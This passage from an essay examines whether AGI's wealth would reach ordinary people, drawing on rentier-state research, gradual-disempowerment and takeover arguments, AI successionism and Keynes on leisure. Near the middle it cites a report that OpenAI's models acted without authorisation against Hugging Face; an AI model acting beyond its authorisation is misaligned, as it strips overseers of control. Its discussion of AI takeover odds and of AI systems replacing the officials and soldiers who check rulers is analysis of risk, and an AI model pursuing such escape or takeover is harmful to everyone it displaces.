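She leaves the measurements for later work, including the hard choice of how much weight to give each part of a good life. A better measure would help a government see whether people were gaining from AGI, but it wouldn't give those people any income.

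People who own little have shared in growth mainly through wages, and those wages have depended on employers needing workers. Restrepo observes that if half of us stopped working today the economy would collapse, whereas after AGI "we would not be missed". People might still earn good money, but as a by-product of compute being scarce and nobody having found a cheaper way to do their particular work. Otherwise they would get their part of the new wealth from shares or land they already owned, or from owners and governments that no longer needed their labour.

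## Would owners and governments still have reason to share the gains?

If the economy no longer needed most people's work, owners and governments would lose one of their main reasons for sharing wealth. *The benevolence of the butcher*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, explains this worry with an imaginary economy in which about 10,000 people own all the AGI and all the robots. Their machines produce everything they want, and they trade the products among themselves, while everyone else has to manage without those products.

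Needing customers would not give owners a reason to share the gains with people who have no property and no saleable skill, though people often argue that it would. A customer's money is useful to a seller only because it buys other people's work or property. Smith's butcher serves neighbours who have something to offer him. Suppose an owner's robots build cars, and he gives his former workers money to buy them. When they buy the cars, he only gets his own money back, so he might as well have given the cars away.

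The people left out couldn't force the owners to share either. According to the post, "Strikes are pointless, because you can't withdraw labour no one wants," and robot soldiers wouldn't refuse to fire on a crowd. Sam Altman once proposed taxing capital to pay every American an income, but the post argues that under these conditions the payment would depend on the owners' kindness.

### The argument in steps

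Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, apply this reasoning to governments as well as companies. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, add culture, and argue that people could lose influence over all three without any AI system rebelling. Their shared argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Owners and governments have looked after ordinary people largely because they needed them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers.
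2. AGI and robots would end that need.
3. People whom nobody needed would struggle to force anyone to share, because strikes, votes and revolts would lose their effect.
4. Goodwill wouldn't make up for this, since owners and governments that spent heavily on people would fall behind rivals that didn't.

If all four are true, most people couldn't count on a share of the wealth from AGI, however great it was. They wouldn't necessarily be poor, though. In Drago and Laine's best case, the world resembles a richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well but people who start without capital can change very little.

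### Were people looked after because they were useful?

A government that taxes its people has a reason to educate them, because skilled workers earn more and pay more tax. Drago and Laine give a similar explanation for why governments provide roads, reliable courts and safety nets. Kulveit and colleagues add that governments that needed willing soldiers and taxpayers had reason to grant political rights. According to research on ancient warfare that Drago and Laine cite, bronze was scarce, so a small elite with bronze weapons could dominate everyone else. Power and wealth became more widely spread after iron, which was plentiful, made it possible to arm much of the population.

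Usefulness can't fully explain why governments support people, though. Rich countries spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom will never work again, and on people too disabled to work. Pensioners have votes, younger workers expect to grow old, and many people think abandoning the elderly would be wrong.

Drago and Laine accept that moral change and growing wealth, as well as the incentive to invest in workers, made governments more caring. AGI would clearly weaken only that incentive. It would make generosity easier to afford, and nobody knows how it would affect people's moral beliefs. The argument therefore depends on how governments behave when they need their people less, and the closest example is states that depend on oil revenue.

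### The evidence from oil states

A *rentier state* gets most of its income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing its people. Its rulers can keep taxes low and buy off opponents, and people who pay little tax may demand less in return. An experiment with 1,863 Indonesian villagers, described in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015), tested part of this explanation. A treatment based on taxation led villagers to monitor officials more closely, but one based on windfall income did not.

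Ross reviews hundreds of studies and finds strong evidence that oil helps dictatorships survive. No country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico made a successful transition to democracy between 1960 and 2008. An analysis that combined 246 estimates from 29 studies also found that oil reduces democracy.

*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), by Haber and Menaldo, disputes this. They object that most studies compared different countries over fairly short periods, so some lasting feature of a country might explain both its reliance on oil and its lack of democracy. They instead tracked each country over time, using data going back to 1800, and found no resource curse.

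Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that the link between oil and democracy depends on the period. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or negotiated better terms. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, the countries without it did so at more than twice the rate of the oil producers. Haber and Menaldo had missed this change because most of the years they studied came before governments controlled the oil money.

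Haber and Menaldo also pointed out that most of the 53 resource-reliant states they examined became more democratic. Andersen and Ross reply that countries without oil became democratic much faster, so the oil states' progress doesn't show that oil was harmless. The link between oil and dictatorship is also unlikely to exist because dictatorship encourages drilling. Ross notes that oil companies explore less in badly governed countries, which should make the link look weaker than it is.

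Andersen and Ross have the better case for the years since 1980. But their evidence covers only a few decades. Many of the most oil-rich dictatorships are also in the Middle East and North Africa, so other features of that region may explain some of the difference.

Findings about who received the oil money also complicate the comparison with AGI, whose revenue currently goes to private companies. One study of five former Soviet countries, cited by Ross, concluded that oil weakened institutions only where the government dominated the industry. Private ownership of AGI might therefore damage democracy less than state ownership would, but it wouldn't ensure that people received a share. When foreign companies kept most of the oil money, it didn't reach the citizens of oil-producing countries.

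### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Norway has used its oil for the benefit of its people. Drago and Laine put its national investment fund at more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. They quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden as saying that Norway already had a stable democracy, an honest bureaucracy and working courts when it discovered oil. Ross finds some support for this explanation. Oil may strengthen rich democracies with good institutions and weaken poorer ones, though studies disagree.

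Norway's government also still relies partly on taxing its people's work and spending, because oil provides only about 30 per cent of its revenue, compared with 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. Norway is good evidence that a democracy can share a windfall, but it doesn't show what would happen if AGI let the government fund itself without working citizens. Drago and Laine suggest watching for such a shift in tax figures. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, and a large rise would mean that governments had come to depend on companies much as rentier states depend on oil.

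Dictatorships with similar resource income have treated their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine cite this comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that rulers such as Oman's built welfare states because they faced credible threats of revolt.

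If that is right, AGI could remove rulers' reason to be generous in such countries. A ruler with automated surveillance and armed drones might have much less to fear from a revolt. Unlike oil, AGI could also replace the soldiers and officials on whom even a dictator depends. And it wouldn't run out as oil does, so he would have no reason to prepare for a time when he needed taxpayers again.

Drago and Laine are less convincing about the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has vast mineral wealth and severe poverty. They value its untapped minerals at over $24 trillion, but a government earns nothing from minerals still in the ground. Ross also finds that oil is the only resource consistently linked to less democracy and worse institutions. The country's long history of war probably explains its poverty better.

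### How much people would still be needed

On Restrepo's account, people might still earn good wages after AGI. But their bargaining power would depend on how much the economy would lose if they stopped working. If their wages came to only 0.25 per cent of all income, as in the earlier example, a general strike would reduce output by about 0.25 per cent, so workers would have almost no bargaining power even if everyone were well paid.

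People would keep more power if robots lagged behind AI. An AGI confined to computers would still need people to grow food, mine metals and repair power lines. *The benevolence of the butcher* considers holding back robots on purpose, but doubts that a society would do so after failing to hold back AGI.

Drago and Laine expect robots to arrive later than AGI, so electricians and farm workers would probably keep their bargaining power longer than accountants. They think large office-based firms would first stop hiring beginners and only later dismiss experienced staff. That would make resistance harder to organise, because people a firm never hired can't strike against it, and its experienced staff would still have jobs to protect.

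### What voters could do

Elected politicians need votes whether or not the voters have jobs. AGI wouldn't in itself take away anyone's right to vote, and a government could still tax companies and pass laws about who receives the money. Data centres are large and use a great deal of electricity, so they would be hard to hide from tax authorities. A majority without wages would have a strong reason to tax the machines, and time to campaign for it. People who can't strike can still do well politically as a group, as pensioners already do.

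Drago and Laine doubt that voters would redistribute much. They cite the historian Walter Scheidel, who concluded that large falls in inequality have come only from war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics. But voters wouldn't need equality to secure a good income. If the economy grew tenfold, everyone could become much richer while the gap between rich and poor widened.

A more serious reply from Kulveit and colleagues is that laws depend on people to carry them out. Suppose a prime minister wants to cancel an election. Today she has to worry that officials will refuse to help, soldiers will disobey and taxpayers will stop paying. If AI systems ran the administration and the army, and taxes on AI companies paid for both, she could ignore all of them. Voters would still have a legal right to an election, but there might be nobody willing and able to enforce it.

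Basic income could make this worse. People whose taxes once funded the government would depend on it for money, and the prime minister could threaten to stop the payments of anyone who protested. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because a measure that protects people from economic loss leaves them more dependent on the state treating them well.

They also think failures would spread from one part of society to another. Companies that grew rich by replacing workers could lobby for weaker rules and fund campaigns to change public opinion, and the new rules would make them richer still. Culture might offer less resistance than before. In the past, beliefs that ruined a community tended to disappear along with it, but AI systems could keep spreading a belief however much it harmed the people who held it.

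This account is plausible, but Kulveit and colleagues support it with examples rather than measurements of how often one failure leads to another. One example is the tobacco industry, which spent decades influencing governments and public attitudes. Yet public health campaigns, taxes and smoking bans eventually cut smoking among American adults from over 40 per cent in the 1960s to little more than 10 per cent. Politics and culture can therefore correct an industry that has influenced them, though in this case the correction took decades and relied on doctors, judges and officials who could act against the industry's wishes.

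Voting therefore gives citizens of an established democracy strong protection at first. Ross reports that short-lived rises in oil income have no consistent effect on democracy, whereas high oil income over a long period helps dictators stay in power. If AGI income has similar effects, voters in rich democracies would have some time to act. But in seven studies of local politics in democracies and partial democracies, windfalls helped elected officials stay in office longer. If voters delay, a government with growing AI revenues might become steadily harder to remove.

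### What competition would do to prices

The economy of 10,000 owners works only if they keep AGI to themselves. If many companies had it, competition would push prices down towards the cost of production, as it does for Smith's butchers. Someone with modest savings or a small pension could buy medical advice, legal help and most manufactured goods for very little.

People shut out of the AGI economy could also trade with one another. A farmer and a builder could still exchange food for a roof, as people do in Restrepo's imaginary zone without AGI. So they would fall into extreme poverty only if owners didn't care about them and they also lost the land, energy and materials they needed to support themselves.

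That could happen through ordinary markets. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems might outcompete people for land and energy even as many other things became cheap. A household that lives on $12,000 a year and spends half of it on rent and energy would save $5,400 if everything else became 90 per cent cheaper. But if its rent and energy bills rose by more than 90 per cent, the increase would exceed that saving and leave the household worse off. The people who would benefit most from competition would therefore be those who owned their homes or whose incomes kept pace with rents.

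### How little sharing might cost

Great wealth could make generosity very cheap. Paying $20,000 a year to each of 8 billion people would cost $160 trillion, more than the world's current annual output of about $120 trillion. If output grew a hundredfold, the same payment would take about 1.3 per cent of it. Even if all that income went to owners in equal amounts and only one in twenty of them cared about other people, those few could cover the whole cost with little more than a quarter of their income.

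Drago and Laine answer that neither greed nor competition has a natural limit. Countries might hesitate to tax AI companies to pay for a basic income, for example, in case they fell behind countries that didn't. This objection is stronger the more an owner or government gives away. Suppose two companies reinvest everything they earn and grow by 20 per cent a year. If one starts giving away 1 per cent of its income, its growth falls to 19.8 per cent, and after 50 years it is about 8 per cent smaller than its rival. If it gives away 30 per cent, its growth falls to 14 per cent, and after 50 years it is a thirteenth of its rival's size.

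So giving away a lot would put an owner or government at a much greater competitive disadvantage than giving away a little. In a world a hundred times richer, a little might be enough to keep everyone comfortable. This is a good reason to doubt that most people would starve in a very rich and peaceful world. The argument is weaker if growth is modest, rents rise as fast as incomes, or a government believes it is about to lose a war and wants every available machine for its army.

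The payment would also depend on some owners, and later their heirs, continuing to care. The recipients would have no way to make them pay.

Even a dependable payment would leave people with little influence. Today, someone without money can still change the world by founding a company, making a discovery or writing a persuasive book. Drago and Laine think AGI would close most of these routes, because anyone with enough capital could buy better work than a talented person could produce. A child's place in society might then depend on whether a relative had joined OpenAI early. Many people might accept that in return for comfort and security, but they could not change the arrangement if they later regretted it.

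### Whether ownership would protect people

If millions of people owned shares in AGI companies, they would have a legal right to part of the profits, whether or not the companies needed their work. Many people already own shares through pension funds, and a government could buy shares on behalf of everyone else. This reply to the argument relies less on goodwill than any of the others.

The history of Europe's landowners gives some reason for caution. Before industrialisation they held most of the capital and dominated politics, so they seemed ideally placed to profit from factories and railways, which needed huge investments. Yet within about two centuries they had become a minor force in most industrial countries, often peacefully. In Crafts's figures for Britain, too, the rise in profits' share of income came out of the landlords' share.

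Landowners' share of wealth fell partly because the most valuable assets changed. Much of the new wealth came from new businesses, which founders often built from small beginnings by reinvesting profits. An investor who spread money across the existing economy would have missed most of that growth. Modern index funds have a similar weakness, because they leave out private companies. Shareholders also struggle to supervise managers, who know far more about the business, and would find it harder still to supervise companies run by AI.

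Even small losses of ownership build up. If existing owners received 99 per cent of the wealth from each new round of investment, and newcomers kept the rest and reinvested it, the original group would own only about 37 per cent of the economy after 100 rounds. Faster growth would make the rounds shorter. The newcomers might include AI systems if these could own property.

But a shrinking share of a growing economy can still be worth a great deal. If people's investments grew by 10 per cent a year while the economy grew by 12 per cent, after 50 years their share would have fallen by about 60 per cent, but they would be worth 117 times as much. The landowners' history is therefore better evidence that owners would lose influence than that they would become poor. Losing influence still matters, because the security of property depends on the government and courts that protect it. *The benevolence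 of the butcher* objects that shares would be mere paper if a few people controlled the machines, and even the landowners, who started with most of the political power, couldn't keep it.

### People in countries that own no AGI

Most of these protections stop at national borders. If an American insurer replaces a call-centre worker in Manila with an AI system in Virginia, the Philippines loses both her wages and the tax on them. The American government can tax the AI company, but she can't vote in American elections. Altman's proposed fund would pay Americans, even if much of the company's income came from replacing workers in other countries.

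Drago and Laine think governments would find it politically very difficult to extend a basic income to foreigners. They also expect people to have fewer chances to emigrate, because rich countries admit many migrants to work. The world might then resemble a caste system in which people's prospects depended on where they were born.

Oil-producing countries escaped a similar position in the 1970s by taking control of their own wells. A country without AGI has no such asset to seize, because the data centres and the companies that own them are abroad. It could tax its citizens' purchases of AI services, but that would raise little if they had lost their incomes. Minerals or cheap energy would support only a few such countries. Others might benefit from rivalry between the United States and China, since each could offer them cheap AI to win them as allies. That help would be a by-product of the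 rivalry and might end with it.

Competition would probably help these countries most. If a capable open-weight model were available, a government that could afford the chips and electricity could run it on its own computers and improve its clinics and schools without anyone's permission. Cash payments from abroad look less likely, even though much wealthier donors could easily afford them. The United Nations set a target in 1970 for rich countries to give 0.7 per cent of their national income in aid, and most of them have never met it.

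## Could AGI develop for the sake of no human at all?

The 10,000 owners in *The benevolence of the butcher* at least enjoy what their machines produce. Some writers think an AGI economy could grow without serving even its owners. Its growth might be an end in itself or serve the machines, and any human gains would be a by-product from the start.

### Growth as its own end

In *Capital* (1867), Karl Marx contrasted two ways of trading. A weaver who sells cloth for £10 and spends the money on food ends up with something she can use. A mill owner who spends £100 on yarn, looms and wages and sells the cloth for £110 ends up with more money, which he can put into more yarn and looms. He has to make something people want, but only as a means of turning £100 into £110, and the process has no end point. Even an owner who isn't greedy has to keep reinvesting, because he would otherwise fall behind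 his competitors.

In *Inhuman Power* (2019), a Marxist study, Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff apply this account to AI. Marx held that only human labour creates new value, so machines alone couldn't keep profits going. Dyer-Witheford and colleagues consider whether AGI would change that. Unlike a loom, which does one job, an AGI could learn new jobs and move between them as a worker does, so it might also take over the worker's part in creating profit. Capital could then expand without any people. Khreiche, in *Book Review*, describes humanity in this scenario as a "human surplus species". According to Agenda Bookshop's description of the book, AI will make people obsolete or leave them as transhumans "working for a wage until the heat death of the universe", unless a communist revolution prevents it.

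Such an economy needn't run out of customers, because firms can sell to each other. A mine sells ore to a robot factory, the factory sells robots to the mine, and both grow. In the early twentieth century the economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky argued that capitalism could in principle carry on with a single worker left, using machines to make more machines. The revolutionary Rosa Luxemburg thought this absurd, since nobody would have a reason to keep building the machines. But each owner might keep building them because his rivals were doing the same.

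Today's economy is far from this. Roughly a quarter of world output goes into investment, and households and governments consume nearly all the rest. NVIDIA's shareholders can spend the $28.1 billion they received in one fiscal quarter on houses and holidays. The Marxist account would look much stronger if investment rose to half or three-quarters of output while consumption stalled.

The proposed remedy is less convincing. Soviet planners had no shareholders, yet for decades they put steel and machinery ahead of consumer goods, partly because they were competing with other states. Competition can apparently make growth an end in itself under private or state ownership. Kulveit and colleagues have a similar worry, but they don't rely on Marx's theory of value.

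The English philosopher Nick Land described much the same process in the 1990s and had no wish to stop it. In *Machinic Desire* he presents the history of capitalism as an artificial intelligence that arrives from the future and builds itself out of human resources. In his essay *Meltdown* he writes that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future."

Land put the argument behind this imagery more plainly in a 2013 post, *Against Orthogonality*. Whatever a system's goal, becoming more intelligent usually helps the system achieve it. A system that puts its own improvement first should therefore outgrow one that devotes part of its effort to something else, such as human comfort. Over time, there would be less and less room for any other aim.

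This forecast assumes that competition continues unchecked, but governments or a single dominant AI might restrain it. The argument is even weaker as a reason to welcome the result, because winning a competition doesn't make something good. Cancer cells, for example, outgrow cells that do something useful for the body.

### Bostrom's empty economy

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an extreme case, a society full of technological wonders with nobody there to benefit. He calls it "a Disneyland without children".

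Bostrom explains how competition could produce such a place. Suppose firms can copy software workers as easily as files. If one version spends a tenth of its running time enjoying music and another spends none, the second does 11 per cent more work on the same chips, so firms copy it. After many rounds, little play, friendship or curiosity remains unless it is profitable. Firms might then find it cheaper to split these minds into specialised modules that pass work to one another. Each module would do its job well, but there might no longer be a mind that felt anything.

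Whether this economy is empty depends on whether the machines are conscious. A river doesn't benefit from flowing faster, because nothing is good or bad for it. On a common view in philosophy, the same is true of any system that feels nothing, however intelligent. If the machines were conscious and enjoyed their existence, the economy would have many beneficiaries, none of them human. If they were conscious and miserable, it would be worse than an empty economy.

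Some philosophers think a being can benefit from getting what it wants even if it feels nothing. On their view, unconscious AGIs with goals might count as beneficiaries, including those in the society Bostrom imagines. Consciousness may also come with general intelligence, in which case competition couldn't remove it. Evolution kept it in humans, but nobody knows whether it was necessary or brains just happened to develop that way.

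It would be hard to find out whether AI systems were conscious by asking them. A system trained on human writing can describe pain convincingly whether or not it has ever felt any, and two systems might do identical work even if only one were conscious. An economy could therefore produce great wealth with no one conscious to enjoy it, even if its machines still claimed to be happy.

### How people might live alongside AGI

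Peregrine falcons do well in many cities, where they nest on tall buildings and eat the pigeons. The people who put up the buildings weren't thinking about falcons. If AGI had aims of its own, people might gain from its activities in a similar way. Relations between animals suggest three forms that coexistence could take:

- *Mutualism*, in which both sides gain. People protect bees because bees pollinate their crops. In Ethiopia, wolves roam among gelada monkeys and leave the young ones alone, apparently because the monkeys' presence makes it easier to catch rodents.
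- *Conflict avoidance*, in which fighting costs more than keeping away. People and jellyfish can hurt each other, but it is easier to swim somewhere else than to wipe out jellyfish.
- *Indifference*, in which the stronger side barely notices the weaker one. Most people go through life without thinking about plankton.

An optimist can point out that relationships like these are far more common in nature than deliberate extermination. Greater capability would make it easier for an AGI to destroy humanity, but also to work with people or stay out of their way. On this reasoning, an AGI's strength alone is no reason to expect it to exterminate humanity.

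That is true, but it doesn't show that the odds would stay the same. Leaving others alone means giving up the use of whatever they occupy, and the stronger side gives up more as it finds more uses for it. A small band of hunters can ignore a swamp that a growing city would drain. Human indifference has been deadly for many rainforest species, though harmless for most plankton. Wild animals now make up only about 4 per cent of the world's mammals by weight, and people and their livestock make up the rest.

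Mutualism would also last only as long as the AGI needed people. An AGI without robots would need people to repair power lines, so it would have good reason to keep those workers healthy. Once it had robots, they could replace human workers as engines replaced working horses. Because of comparative advantage, the AGI might still gain from trading with people, but that would not give it a reason to leave them their land. Coexistence therefore looks most likely in the early years, while the AGI still depends on human labor.

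### Would slight kindness be enough?

An AGI that had no use for people might still care about them a little, and *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a post on LessWrong, argues that this could be enough for it to keep them alive and comfortable. Doing so would take only some matter and computing power, out of a reachable universe of about 4 billion galaxies. People treat factory-farmed animals badly in order to extract something from them. A very advanced AI would have nothing to extract from humanity, so it would not have this reason to make human lives worse.

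The post compares this with discovering a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most people would probably want to let them live well if doing so were safe and took few resources. AI systems that learned from human writing might pick up at least that much concern for humans. Humanity would then survive in comfort but permanently lose nearly all of what it might otherwise have had.

Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, made a similar case in 2023. He suggested that AI might devote something like a trillionth of its resources to respecting the wishes of existing creatures. A trillionth of the Sun's output is about 20 times the energy humanity now uses. Even so, that year he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent and the chance that most people would die because of one at 11 per cent.

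Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered this sort of argument in a 2024 essay about sunlight. The Earth catches about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose almost nothing by letting that light through. But the same fraction of a $170 billion fortune is $77, and a billionaire who can afford to give a stranger $77 still won't do it unless he wants to.

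In the discussion of the LessWrong post, defenders reply that billionaires do give money away, and that they refuse most requests because there are so many, whereas humanity would be a single, unusually conspicuous case. They add that people spend money to save endangered species they have no use for. Critics point to the species people didn't save and to what happened to many indigenous peoples.

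Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the institute, has a deeper objection. He thinks human kindness came from a particular history, in which our ancestors lived in small groups and did better if they cared about relatives and allies. Developers train AI in a very different way, so it may end up with quite different drives. Even a drive that resembled kindness might not be good for people. An AI that cared slightly about the wishes of existing creatures would still have to settle which creatures count, which of their wishes matter and what it means to satisfy them. Most possible answers wouldn't leave people living lives they would choose.

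In the discussion of the LessWrong post, one commenter defending the argument accepts that an AI in a hurry might let everyone die and later restart humanity from genetic data and internet archives. That would preserve "the future of humanity" in some sense, but nobody alive today would enjoy it. The hurry matters because the Earth would be nearly all of an AI's resources at the beginning, though only a tiny part of them eventually.

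Christiano seems right that sparing humans would take few of an AI's resources, at least once it has spread beyond the Earth. Soares's point about what the AI would care for is harder to answer, and current systems don't settle it. Chatbots usually write considerately about people, yet OpenAI's models acted without authorisation against the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. Considerate language is therefore poor evidence of what a much more powerful system would do.

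### Altman's Labrador

If an AI did care for people, it might keep them like pets. In 2015 the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson asked Elon Musk whether a superintelligence would domesticate us. "We'll be like a pet labrador if we're lucky," Musk replied, according to Motherboard's *Elon Musk on Superintelligent Robots*.

Sam Altman rejected that future at the New York Times' DealBook Summit in late 2026. Business Today quotes him as saying, "I don't want to be a Labrador. I want my kids to be Labradors." The second sentence is almost certainly missing a "don't", because the article says he worried about people losing their agency. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also said they strongly disagreed with gradually handing control to AI.

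A well-kept Labrador gets food, company and medical care that no wild dog could find, and its owner may love it, so the benefit is intended. But the owner also decides where it lives, whether it has puppies and when a vet should end its life. Laws against cruelty protect it only because other people enforce them. If AI systems kept people, there might be no outside party to enforce such protections for us.

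Keepers can also change what their animals want. In 2016 researchers led from Cambridge found that nearly a quarter of Labradors carry a gene variant linked to greater appetite and weight. The variant was much more common in assistance dogs, possibly because food-motivated dogs are easier to train. An AI that aimed to keep people contented might likewise find it easier to change their wishes than to fulfil them. People might then be sincerely grateful for lives that earlier generations would have refused.

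### Humans who work for ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer examines the hope that a superintelligence would be safer as a loyal servant than as a kind owner. He puts humans in the superintelligence's place, imagining that they faithfully serve ants, and assumes that somebody has solved the technical problem of making them do it. He uses "alignment" to mean doing what the ants would want, as the ants themselves understand it.

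In his first story, the humans build bridges for the colony and spear anteaters, but never study disease, so an epidemic destroys many colonies. Giving the humans more freedom doesn't necessarily help. In the next story, they love killing anteaters, so they set up huge anteater farms and release the animals beside the nests to kill them. Some ants get eaten each time. The ants couldn't have forbidden the farms in advance, because they have no idea what a farm is.

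Restrictions can prevent this, but they also prevent much of the good the humans could do. Conitzer tries several:

- Humans who may study but must keep to their old tasks identify a deadly fungus and do nothing about it.
- Humans who may only give advice can tell the ants where to find food, but can't explain infection to them.
- Humans who may take only actions that ants would recognise can lead a sick ant away from the nest, but can't develop a drug against the fungus.
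- Humans who may do anything except alter the anthill fill the galaxy with laboratories for the protection of ants, who stay on Earth and never learn that other planets exist.

In another story, the humans try to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything humans do. A council debates the question and has engineers accelerate some ants to nearly the speed of light, so those ants can watch other colonies develop faster. The ants can't confirm that this is what they would have wanted, and Conitzer doubts the question has an answer.

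These humans are all trying to serve ants, so any benefit is intended, but none of the arrangements is clearly good for the ants. If AI became as far beyond people as people are beyond ants, building it to serve us might not be enough to make it useful or safe.

Conitzer's comparison probably overstates the difficulty for ordinary benefits. Ants can't understand an explanation of disease, but people can often judge a result without understanding the method. A patient can ask a surgeon to save her sight and know afterwards whether he has. The stories are more troubling for choices that would change what people are or what they want, because the person who judges the result isn't quite the person who asked for it. Conitzer allows that many alignment researchers may have a much smaller gap in mind.

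The limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* are also meant to keep the gap small. They would help with Conitzer's problem, but people would miss out on whatever only a far more intelligent AI could discover.

### AI systems as successors

Not everyone wants AI to serve people. Musk says that the Google co-founder Larry Page once called him a "specieist", Fortune reported in April 2026 as Musk's suit against OpenAI came to trial. The physicist Max Tegmark described the same dispute in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. Tegmark wrote that Page saw digital life as the natural and desirable next step in the evolution of the universe, and expected things to go well if people let digital minds be free.

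Others have defended similar views. The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines our "mind children" in 1988 and expected them to inherit the world much as ordinary children do. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, argued in 2023 that AI will inevitably succeed humans and that people should plan for this rather than fear it. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella uses the term "worthy successor" for an AI so capable and morally valuable that a person would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future.

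The moral case starts from the idea that if a machine can suffer or enjoy its life, what it is made of seems a poor reason to ignore its welfare. Carl Shulman and Bostrom added in 2020 that digital minds might turn resources into well-being much more efficiently than people do. Suppose $10,000 a year could support either one contented person or 100 equally contented digital minds. Someone who wanted the greatest total happiness would then spend the money on the digital minds. On this view, human losses could be justified, and any human gains would be incidental to a much larger good.

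The gravest risk is that the successors might feel nothing. Humanity would then have handed everything over, probably irreversibly, to the society Bostrom describes, which is technologically advanced but has no one in it to benefit. Arguments for letting AI succeed us therefore need much better evidence of machine consciousness than anyone has. If succession is inevitable, we have reason to prepare for it, but its inevitability wouldn't show that the successors are conscious or that succession is good.

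Even a conscious machine might make a bad successor to humanity. In his 2018 essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, Christiano separated the question of whether an AI deserves moral concern from the question of whether it would make a good successor. A being can deserve kindness and still do terrible things with power, as a cruel child deserves care but shouldn't command an army. Knowing that a machine is intelligent doesn't tell us what it would do with the future either.

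Moravec's comparison with children has a further weakness. Parents usually choose to have children, and bring them up for years before leaving them anything. But a few companies could create a successor to the whole of humanity without asking anyone else. Most of the people it replaced would have had no part in that decision, and might not regard it as their child.

The philosopher Bernard Williams questioned whether favouring humanity is a prejudice like racism. In *The Human Prejudice* he imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without us. He thought that anyone persuaded to side with the aliens would have misunderstood their own position, because humans make moral judgements from within human life. His argument supports some loyalty to our own kind but doesn't justify cruelty to other minds, just as most parents put their own children first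 but still think other children's pain matters.

The case for machine welfare is also a better argument for sharing with humans than for replacing them. A society of digital minds with the resources of many stars could support 8 billion people with a negligible fraction of its wealth. If those minds cared about well-being wherever it occurs, as their human supporters do, they would have no good reason to withhold that support.

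## Do wealth, free time and scientific progress make culture flourish?

If people received a comfortable share of the wealth from AGI, whether by design or as a by-product, many would have much more free time, but culture would not necessarily flourish. In a flourishing culture, many people make, understand and care about art, learning and shared ways of life, and some of what they make is very good. A large output of songs and films is not enough, because a few companies could supply it to people who only watched and listened.

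### What Keynes expected

The British economist John Maynard Keynes imagined such a future in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), at the start of the Great Depression. He predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high within a hundred years if there were no major wars or large rise in population. People would share the remaining work, each doing perhaps 15 hours a week, partly because most would be unhappy with nothing to do. Their lasting problem would be how to live "wisely and agreeably and well".

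He was right about income. Output per person in Britain and the United States is now roughly five or six times what it was in 1930, despite a world war and a fourfold rise in the world's population.

He was much less accurate about hours, since full-time employees in Britain still work about 37 a week. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* dates the end of the long fall in working hours to the 1980s and argues that the well-off have taken most of the productivity gains since then. That may explain why a shop assistant can't afford to work 15 hours a week, but not why surgeons and lawyers, who could afford to, often work longer than anyone else.

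Keynes's essay offers a possible answer in its distinction between needs that we feel whatever our neighbours have, such as hunger, and needs that we satisfy only by having more than they do. A house near the best school is a need of the second kind. When everyone's income doubles, families bid more for the same few houses, so nobody can cut their hours without falling behind. Still, people now start work later in life, take paid holidays and often live for twenty years after they retire, so the share of adult life they spend at work has fallen further than the working week has.

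The art of living is harder to measure. Keynes was gloomy about it because he thought most of the rich of his day, who already had leisure, had used it badly. He quotes an old charwoman's epitaph for herself, which looks forward to doing nothing in heaven while others sing. Keynes thought a life of leisure would be tolerable only for those who joined in the singing, "and how few of us can sing!" He may have been too pessimistic on this point. In a 2022 survey by the National Endowment for the Arts, about half of American adults had made or performed art in the previous year, counting everything from singing to needlework.

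### How productivity could reach the arts

Rich patrons can commission more work and well-paid audiences can buy more tickets, but they may prefer to spend the money on cars, or all listen to the same few stars. In the 1960s, the economists William Baumol and William Bowen also pointed out that live performance becomes relatively expensive as other things get cheaper. Four players take as long to perform a Beethoven quartet today as they did in 1826, but their pay has to keep up with what they could earn elsewhere.

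Productivity can also give people time and schooling. Someone who works four days a week can paint on the fifth, unless she spends it looking after her father. School can teach her to enjoy a difficult novel or follow what a violinist is doing. But a government that pays for education only to get productive workers may cut music first. If Drago and Laine are right, AGI would also weaken its reason to pay for other subjects.

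Scientific progress most obviously helps culture by making tools better and cheaper. The metal paint tube, which an American painter patented in 1841, made it much easier to paint outdoors, and the Impressionists used it widely. But cheap tools also increase the number of works competing for an audience, and they do little to help a writer whose government bans her books.

### Creative people in European cities

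If wealth were the main thing culture needed, prosperous cities should have produced and attracted the most creative people. In *Creativity over time and space* (2022), Serafinelli and Tabellini tested this for Europe from the eleventh to the nineteenth century. They took 21,906 notable people in the arts, humanities, science and business from Freebase, a public database that drew heavily on Wikipedia. For each city and century, they counted those born there per 1,000 inhabitants, and those born elsewhere who died there.

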